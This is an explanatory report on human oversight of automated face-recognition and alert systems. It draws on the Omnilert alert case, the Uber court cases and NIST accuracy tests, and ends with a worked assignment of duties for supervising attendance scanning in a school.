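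According to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, the complaint alleges that Omnilert's own human reviewers looked at the image first, missed the error and forwarded the alert. The district's account does not mention these reviewers. If the allegation is true, they missed an error that the district's staff then caught within two minutes. The complaint also alleges that the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original alert without checking that it was still active. A screenshot does not update when reviewers cancel the alert, so anyone who forwards it after that passes on outdated information.

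The students want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using such systems until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. Their lawyers also recommend that cancellations go automatically into the police dispatch system and that nobody override one unless the designated reviewers agree. The automatic entry looks like the better safeguard, because it would have worked even if everyone at the school had missed the text. Requiring agreement would probably have stopped the principal's call too, but reviewers can cancel a real alert by mistake, and a principal who sees a gun in person must still be free to call the police.

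### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided a case brought by four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. The software looked for signs of fraud rather than comparing faces. Uber argued that people made the final decision, because two members of its operational risk team reviewed each case and its protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's output.

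In 2021 a lower court accepted Uber's account of human review, but the appeal court held that Uber had closed three of the four drivers' accounts by automated processing alone, according to *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati. Uber had not explained how its staff influenced those decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers. The court accepted that a person had been involved in the fourth driver's case, because Uber had held an interview before closing the account.

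The Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had failed to show that the reviews by its staff in Kraków were more than symbolic. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) puts this more strongly, summarising the court's view of the reviews as "only a symbolic act". The staff may have studied the files carefully, but according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court had no examples or figures of the team speaking to a driver after a warning and then deciding what to do.

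A school could face the same demand for proof if it refused a pupil an exam place over attendance. A written policy that the head reviews every case would not be enough, because Uber had a similar policy, but a record of a conversation with the pupil might help. However, an interview does not ensure the right decision, since the fourth driver had one and still lost the account.

Uber as a company had to answer for the three decisions, and the court did not single out the reviewers. The court also held that trade secrets did not justify refusing to tell the drivers about the automated decision-making. Uber was slow to comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay penalties, which amounted to 584,000 euros according to the drivers' union, ADCU (*Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*). A disclosure order may therefore need a financial penalty to have any effect.

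In a later collective claim, described in Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a Dutch foundation argues that Uber also sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without human intervention.

### The courier whom the face check rejected

Pa Edrissa Manjang's case is closer to an attendance system because it involved face recognition. Manjang began delivering for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire in November 2019. Couriers had to take selfies to get work through the app, and software used the selfies to verify their identity. He had continual trouble with these checks, and Uber Eats removed him from the platform in 2021, according to *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*, published by Britain's equality regulator, the EHRC. The EHRC and the drivers' union paid for his case.

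Manjang, who is Black, brought a claim for indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation in October 2021, arguing that the software was less likely to recognise Black people. Uber replied that he had lost access because of human error unrelated to his race, not because of the software, according to BCLP's *UK HR Two Minute Monthly* (2024). Biometric Update's *Uber Eats settles driver's biometric ID verification discrimination case* reports that Manjang said Uber claimed to involve humans in the checks but had not done so in his.

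In Amsterdam, Uber had relied on its human reviewers to show that the decisions were not automated. In Manjang's case, it argued that a human mistake, not the software, was at fault. Human involvement helped to protect the automated process from legal challenge in both cases, though the two positions do not strictly contradict each other because they concern different systems and workers. A school that blamed the gate teacher for a wrong entry would be using the same defence. A parent could judge that defence only from a log showing what the camera recorded, who saw it and whether that person could change it.

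*Uber Eats settles driver’s facial recognition discrimination claim* (Moss, 2024) reports that the tribunal refused to throw out Manjang's claim and that the judge largely confirmed that decision in September 2023. The parties settled in March 2024, before the final hearing. *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case* (BBC News) reports that Manjang received an undisclosed sum and was working for Uber Eats again. The settlement left open whether the software was biased, whether a person had reviewed his checks and, if so, what that person did wrong.

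Getting that far also took almost two and a half years and the support of two organisations. A pupil wrongly marked absent is unlikely to have that much time or support, so a school needs a much quicker way to hear complaints.

### Whether any supervisor can make it acceptable

Some critics think schools should not scan faces at all, whoever supervises the system. In 2024 the UN Special Rapporteur on the right to education, Farida Shaheed, recommended that states ban face recognition in schools. Special Rapporteurs are independent experts, so the recommendation does not bind any government.

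The main argument for a ban is that pupils cannot freely consent. Schools often need consent from a pupil or parent to use biometric data lawfully, and it only counts if people can refuse without suffering for it. Pupils usually have to attend school, and they depend on its staff for marks and references. A child who refuses may also have to stand in a separate queue in front of classmates. In Skellefteå, guardians gave explicit consent and students could decline, but the regulator still considered the consent invalid.

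In February 2020, the administrative court in Marseille, France, annulled a regional plan to test face-recognition gates at two high schools, in Nice and Marseille. It held that a signed form did not guarantee free consent from pupils who were under the school's authority, and that the region had not shown why badges would not be enough. The court annulled the plan even though the gates were meant to help the staff who controlled the entrances.

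A second argument is that the checks are out of proportion to their purpose. *UK data watchdog finds Essex school’s use of facial recognition* (2024), by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, objects to "border-style identity checks just to get a school meal". A supervisor can correct Meera's attendance record but can't make the scan less intrusive or undo the theft of her face template, since she can't change her face.

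Those who would allow the technology under conditions reply that consent can be real if a school works to make it so, and the ICO roughly agrees. According to the ICO's *Essex school reprimanded after using facial recognition technology for canteen payments* (2024), an organisation that wants to use face recognition "legally and responsibly" must have an impact assessment in place. The ICO welcomed Chelmer Valley's move to explicit consent from pupils. English law also gives each pupil a veto and requires an alternative that disadvantages nobody, which addresses part of the Swedish regulator's concern.

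The disagreement is therefore about whether pupils can refuse freely. A school could collect some evidence on this by recording how many pupils refuse, how long they wait for lunch compared with the others, and whether staff ask them to reconsider. If a tenth of pupils refuse and get their lunch just as quickly, refusal is probably a real choice. If none refuse, they might all be happy with the system or too afraid to refuse.

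The requirement that face recognition be necessary is harder to avoid. Where teachers know their pupils and report attendance honestly, a roll call does the same job without biometric data. The case for face recognition is stronger where registers are often false, as with the "dummy admissions" in Jammu and Kashmir or the invented pupils that Karnataka is worried about. But a government that distrusts its registers has good reason not to let pupils opt out, because anyone who wanted to cheat would then use the alternative, so consent is likely to be weakest where face recognition is most useful.

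A ban also has drawbacks. It would leave those governments with inspections and paper lists, which have not stopped false registers. It can also push schools towards another biometric. New York, for example, still lets districts consider fingerprints. But these are arguments about the value of the technology. A better supervisor for the camera would reduce errors but would not address the objection about consent.

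### What cases can show about causes and frequency

A well-documented case can establish how a failure happened. In Baltimore County, recorded times show that reviewers cancelled the alert 11 minutes before the principal reported it, so a slow review did not cause the failure. Investigators can also find causes that few researchers would have thought to test, such as a text message that goes unnoticed while someone enlarges a picture. Manjang's case is much weaker evidence because it was settled before a tribunal decided between the two accounts.

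Even a thorough investigation starts from a known bad outcome, which can make a contributing factor look more important than it was. Other principals may have received alerts in the same confusing format and noticed the cancellation every time. To find out how much the format mattered, the district would have to compare it with another format, for example in a drill.

Individual cases cannot show how common a failure is, because nobody knows how many similar events went unreported. Baltimore County has had thousands of alerts and one widely reported armed response to a cancelled alert. The available reports do not record how often someone called the police about a cancelled alert and the visit ended without incident, so dividing the one response by the number of alerts would give a very low but unreliable rate.

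For attendance, the missing cases are probably far more numerous. Pupils wrongly marked present seldom complain, and a parent may get a wrong absence corrected with one phone call that no regulator or journalist hears about. If each wrong entry independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a published case, the chance of no published case after 10,000 wrong entries would be (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37 per cent. By comparison, a 1 per cent failure rate among Karnataka's 5.2 million pupils would mean 52,000 failed scans each time schools took the register, though teachers would presumably correct many of them.

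The absence of a ruling on a wrong attendance mark is therefore weak evidence that such marks are rare. Publicity, on the other hand, makes serious errors seem more common than they are, because an incident in which guns are pointed at a teenager gets more attention than a missed lunch. Estimating the error rate requires checking a random sample of entries, including those that nobody has complained about.

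## Accuracy tests and a worked assignment of duties for one school

The best face-recognition software now rarely fails on good photographs of adults, but children, siblings, old enrolment pictures and poor cameras still cause errors in schools. A school therefore can't take its own error rate from a laboratory test. It can still calculate how much staff time a given error rate would take up and how many records someone must check to find the errors that nobody reports.

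### NIST's results in 2026

NIST runs developers' algorithms on large sets of photographs that the developers cannot see. By March 2026 its one-to-one test covered more than 350 algorithms. One from Iris ID ranked 112th on photographs from border crossings, yet it missed only 1.08 per cent of the pairs that showed the same person, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. The threshold was strict enough to accept only one in a million pairs of different people.

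A gate terminal that searches the school roll is closer to NIST's one-to-many test. NEC's algorithm had a miss rate of 0.15 per cent in that test in July 2024, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) reports that the gaps between developers were narrowing by August 2026. That month one supplier, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), announced top results for its algorithm in the same test. Progress has depended on the type of picture. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition* (2025), Klare found that one-to-one accuracy on police mugshots had hardly changed in three years, while the error rate for matching visa photographs with border photographs had fallen by about a third.

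In *Face Recognition*, a talk about NIST's tests, Grother (2026) says a search will succeed every time if the algorithm is a recent, leading one, the person is in the database, the stored picture is not too old, and the new picture is unaltered and reasonably clear. In one demonstration, ten algorithms searched a database of 12 million people using other photographs of Grother, including one in full profile, and ranked his 2004 portrait first. The remaining errors mainly involve very poor pictures, long-term ageing, children and injuries.

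Old software does much worse than recent software. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart, while two from 2024 and 2025 matched them easily. A school should therefore ask which version it is buying and whether the contract includes updates.

The school should also ask whether NIST has tested that version, although NIST's tests do not certify a product. Singal's *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (2026) reports that, since October 2026, newcomers to the one-to-many test have first had to reach a minimum one-to-one accuracy. Of the several kinds of score the tests produce, the useful one for a school is accuracy at a fixed threshold. NIST recommends this measure for automated uses such as aircraft boarding, where false matches must be rare and staff seldom step in.

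### Children and old photographs

Grother's figures on ageing start at age 12. The best evidence on younger pupils comes from Singh, Bahmani and Schuckers (2024), *Longitudinal Evaluation of Child Face Recognition and the Impact of Underlying Age*. They used the MagFace algorithm to compare earlier and later photographs of each of 330 children aged 3 to 18, taken at six-month intervals over eight years. The table shows the percentage of same-child pairs that MagFace failed to match, at a threshold that wrongly matched one in 1,000 pairs of different children.

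| Age at enrolment | After 0.5–2 years | After 2.5–4 years | After 4.5–6 years | After 6.5–8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 13.3 | 36.9 |
| 5.5–7 | 2.1 | 4.8 | 14.1 | 19.8 |
| 7.5–9 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 14.3 | 34.4 |
| 9.5–11 | 1.1 | 4.6 | 11.3 | 24.5 |
| 11.5–13 | 0.3 | 4.2 | 10.8 | 27.8 |
| All ages | 1.5 | 4.3 | 12.8 | 28.7 |

The last column is the least reliable, because it includes only 20 children from the youngest group and four from the oldest. But the overall trend is clear. A picture taken when a child starts primary school will be of little use by the time the child leaves.

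Taking new pictures once a year would keep every pupil in the first column. Taking them twice a year would probably not improve matching. *Longitudinal Evaluation of Child Face Recognition*, by Singh and Schuckers, presents earlier results in which MagFace matched 98.2 per cent of pairs after six months and 98.3 per cent after a year.

The choice of software mattered more. ArcFace, another algorithm in the same comparison, matched only 88.1 per cent after a year. The tool that finds and crops the face also made a difference. One such tool, OpenCV, did well with adults but less well with children. A school should therefore ask the vendor for results on children the same ages as its pupils.

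The low miss rates also depend on a loose threshold. When Singh and colleagues made it ten times stricter, misses across all ages and time gaps rose from 4.5 to 17.8 per cent. Yet one false match in 1,000 comparisons is too many for a search of a whole school. If *f* is the false match rate and *N* is the number of other pupils searched, the chance that at least one of them passes the threshold is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. That is 63 per cent for 999 other pupils in a school and about 3 per cent for the 29 others in a class. The right child will usually still have the highest score, but the lower chance of a false match is a strong reason to search one class at a time.

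A threshold chosen for adults can produce more false matches among young children. In an older test of a commercial algorithm, a threshold that produced false matches in 0.1 per cent of comparisons between adults produced them in 1.3 per cent of comparisons at age four and 1 per cent at age five.

Teenagers' faces change quickly too. Grother reports that a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI failed to recognise 15.5 per cent of females and 22.3 per cent of males from pictures taken ten years earlier, when they were young teenagers. Some algorithms did much better. Few pupils spend ten years at one school, but a state-wide database could easily hold pictures that old.

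### Twins, siblings and other look-alikes

Better photographs do little to separate people who look alike. According to NIST, false matches occur mainly because two faces are similar, even in pristine pictures. In 2025 NIST showed two algorithms that each matched one twin to the other, and a NIST scientist to her sister. Fewer than one in two million ordinary pairs of different people would score as high. A threshold strict enough to tell such lookalikes apart would probably reject many pupils' own photographs.

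About 3 per cent of babies born in the United States are twins or other multiples, and Grother puts identical twins at 0.7 per cent of the population. An American school of 1,000 pupils might therefore have about 30 twins, seven of them identical, as well as many other siblings. Grother quotes a warning from Apple that its Face ID is more likely to make a false match between twins or similar-looking siblings, and among children under 13.

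Grother lists twins and siblings among the cases where a human may do better than software, if the pictures are good enough. A school could ask parents about twins at enrolment and have the class teacher mark their attendance by hand from the start.

False match rates also vary between ethnic groups. In one of Grother's examples, an algorithm set to produce a false match in one search in 500 produced one in about 16 for East Asian women. A school's list is much shorter than the databases in these tests, so a school should get fewer false matches, though some groups could still get more than others. Demographic differences persisted in NIST's September 2026 one-to-one results, according to Singal's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026).

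### Why a classroom phone does worse

The children in the study by Singh and colleagues sat for a 20-megapixel camera in steady indoor light, with neutral expressions. The researchers also removed extremely blurry pictures and those with difficult poses. A teacher who photographs a whole class can't discard such images without marking some pupils absent.

Grother uses "capture envelope" to mean the range of pose, lighting, sharpness and other conditions within which the software is expected to work. One of his slides gives a limit of five degrees for turning the head and for tilting it up or down. Leading algorithms can handle much larger angles, as the profile picture shows, but turning the head tends to increase both false non-matches and false matches.

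Distance is another difficulty. Suppose a webcam's picture is 1,280 pixels wide and covers eight metres at the back of a classroom. A child's face, about 15 centimetres wide, takes up only 24 pixels. Grother warns that a picture measuring 32 by 24 pixels can produce a high score against the wrong person. A poor camera can therefore cause the system to mark the wrong pupils present, as well as miss pupils who are there.

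An app may score each picture's quality, but Singal's *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* (2026) reports that a poor score does not always predict a failed match. Staff who enrol a pupil should therefore also run a test match.

The product may also differ from the software that NIST tested. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) describes the submitted algorithms as prototypes from developers' laboratories. No laboratory test includes the school's Wi-Fi or pupils hiding behind one another.

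In the 20 timed roll calls in Cascavel, Brazil, the app missed 8.9 per cent of pupils, about six times the rate that Singh and colleagues found within two years of enrolment. The algorithms, thresholds and ages all differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the phone. To find its own rate, a school has to run a trial in its classrooms while a teacher also calls the roll.

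### How much work the misses create

The school and figures in this example are invented for illustration. The school has 1,000 pupils, all of whom are present and scan their faces on arrival and after lunch, making 2,000 scans a day. Staff need two minutes to identify each unrecognised pupil, correct the entry and send the pupil to class.

| False non-match rate | Unrecognised scans a day | Staff time a day |
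|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 4 | 8 minutes |
| 1% | 20 | 40 minutes |
| 5% | 100 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 8.9%, as in Cascavel | 178 | 5 hours 56 minutes |

The work is spread unevenly over the day. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, ten of the failures happen in the morning. If everyone arrives within 20 minutes, handling those ten failures occupies one person at the gate full-time. At 5 per cent, the gate needs five people.

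Suppose the system replaces a three-minute roll call, taken twice a day in each of 40 classes, which used four hours of teachers' time a day. With a 1 per cent miss rate, the school saves 3 hours 20 minutes a day, before subtracting the time for enrolment and checks. At 5 per cent it saves 40 minutes, and at Cascavel's rate it loses almost two hours.

The two minutes per correction matter as much as the error rate. A class teacher who knows the pupils and can correct an entry with one tap might need only 15 seconds. Even 178 corrections would then take about 45 minutes, so a school with a mediocre camera may gain more from a better correction screen than from better recognition software.

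### The same pupils, day after day

Recognition failures cluster on certain pupils, because the same old photograph or the same pair of thick glasses causes trouble every day. With two scans a day over a 190-day year, a 1 per cent failure rate averages about four failures per pupil, but a pupil whom the system misses 30 per cent of the time is missed 114 times.

Twenty such pupils would account for 12 of the school's 20 daily failures. The system would miss the other 980 only about 0.4 per cent of the time. If old photographs are the cause, the office could remove more than half the work by taking 20 new ones.

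To find these pupils, the school could flag anyone with three failed scans in ten school days. If the scans are independent of each other, this rule would catch about 96 per cent of pupils with a 30 per cent miss rate. It would wrongly flag about one in 1,000 pupils with a 1 per cent miss rate.

Because misses cluster on certain pupils, the school also needs a firm rule that no pupil is penalised or loses a meal because of a non-match alone. If lunch depended on one scan, the kitchen would turn away ten children a day at a 1 per cent miss rate, and a pupil with a 30 per cent miss rate would lose 57 lunches a year. The kitchen should serve the child first and let the office correct the record afterwards, which at worst means giving away a few extra meals.

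The same rule should cover exam places, detentions and messages to parents about truancy. A failed scan can start a check, but a person must confirm that the pupil was absent before the school takes any other action. The school should not discipline a teacher just for making many manual entries, since several of the 20 pupils could be in one class.

### Finding errors that nobody reports

An unrecognised pupil holds up the queue, but a false match usually doesn't, so someone has to go looking for it. If a share *p* of the records is wrong and a checker picks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one wrong record is

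1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose 0.5 per cent of the school's records are wrong, or ten a day. A check of 50 records has about a 22 per cent chance (1 − 0.995^50) of finding at least one error, so a head who hears that all 50 were correct has learned very little. A check of 600 has about a 95 per cent chance, and the school could reach that number in 12 school days by checking 50 records a day.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful when the same pupils' records account for most of them. Suppose the 0.5 per cent error rate comes entirely from five pupils whose records are always wrong. A checker who follows one class of 30 for ten days sees 600 records, but the class has only about a 14 per cent chance of including any of the five. The checker should visit different classes and vary the time of day.

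The check must also happen while the pupils are in the room. The checker calls the roll in two classes of 25 and compares the result with the register. Noting the camera's original entry as well as any correction by the teacher lets the school tell whether a mistake came from the camera or the teacher.

### Who does what

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organisations document who is responsible for a system, decide how people will oversee it and have a way to switch it off. Grother's slides cite a risk-management requirement to document the effects of all possible errors. For a school, these errors include wrongly marking a child present as well as turning a child away.

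Grother advises organisations to collect data on how often false matches happen, watch for differences between groups and find out who is mistaken for whom. If there are too many false matches, they can raise the threshold or ask the developer to fix the algorithm. To compare products, a school can ask each vendor for its error rates as defined in ISO/IEC 19795-1, an international standard on testing biometric systems.

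The table applies this to the example school. An asterisk marks an entry based on published guidance or law. The other entries, and all the times and numerical limits, are suggestions. A real school would replace the job titles with people's names.

| Task | Named person | Deputy | Power to act | Time allowed | Record kept | When it goes higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | Office manager, with training* | Attendance clerk | Take, test and replace pictures | 3 minutes per pupil, once a year | Who supervised, problems, test result* | Two failed tests: pupil goes on the manual register and technician investigates |
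| Unrecognised pupil | Gate teacher | Second gate teacher | Mark the pupil present without approval | 2 minutes | Every failed scan* | Third failure in ten school days: office manager re-enrols the pupil* |
| Pupil wrongly marked present | Class teacher | Cover teacher | Correct the entry and report the pupil missing | Immediately | Whom the software mistook for whom* | Pupil not found in 10 minutes: deputy head. Same mistake twice: technician |
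| Random checks | Head of year | Another head of year | Call the roll in any class | 10 minutes a day | Camera's entry, teacher's entry, who was there | Seven wrong records in 600: deputy head |
| Complaint | Deputy head | Head | Correct the register and every system that used it | Before lunch if a meal is at stake, otherwise two school days | Complaint and outcome* | Family still disagrees: governors, with advice from the data protection officer |
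| Outage | Office manager | Attendance clerk | Move the whole school to paper lists | 5 minutes | Start and end times, paper lists, who copied them in | Outage lasts into a second day: deputy head contacts the provider |
| Supervisor's absence | Deputy head | Office manager | Reassign duties and activate the deputy's own login | Before the gate opens | Daily rota | No trained person free: paper register that day |
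| Suspending the system | Head | Deputy head | Stop it without the provider's agreement | Same day | Reason and error counts | Provider and regulator, if the system is high-risk*. Governors approve a restart |

The enrolment entries and the advice to log failed scans and re-enrol pupils come from the UK security authority's guidance on doors to secure buildings. The separation of roles, in which the office manager enrols pupils, teachers staff the gate and the technician runs the software, comes from the same guidance. The complaint record follows the ICO's advice. The duty to inform the provider and regulator comes from Article 26 of the AI Act, which does not yet apply.

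The limit of seven wrong records allows for chance variation. If the true error rate were 0.5 per cent, a check of 600 records would find three wrong on average, and seven or more only about 3 per cent of the time. A result that high suggests something has changed, such as a software update or a new camera position.

The head also needs to decide in advance when to suspend the system. In this school, one reason would be a miss rate above 5 per cent for a whole week, because the system would then save hardly any time. Another would be a group of pupils whose scans fail at more than twice the rate of everyone else's over a month, even after the school retakes their photographs. The deputy head should first check that one or two pupils don't account for the whole difference. A single false match that hides a missing child should be enough to stop the system until the school knows the cause.

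The technician can change the threshold, but the head should approve each change. A stricter threshold sends more pupils to the gate teacher, so the head should check the staff rota before approving it.

At a 1 per cent miss rate, the gate work takes 40 minutes a day and the random checks take 10. Enrolment takes 50 hours a year, or about 16 minutes per school day. The total is a little over an hour a day, not counting complaints or outages. The school should free that time in the timetables of the people named in the table, because a gate teacher who is due in a classroom at 8.30 can't also deal with the last child in the queue.
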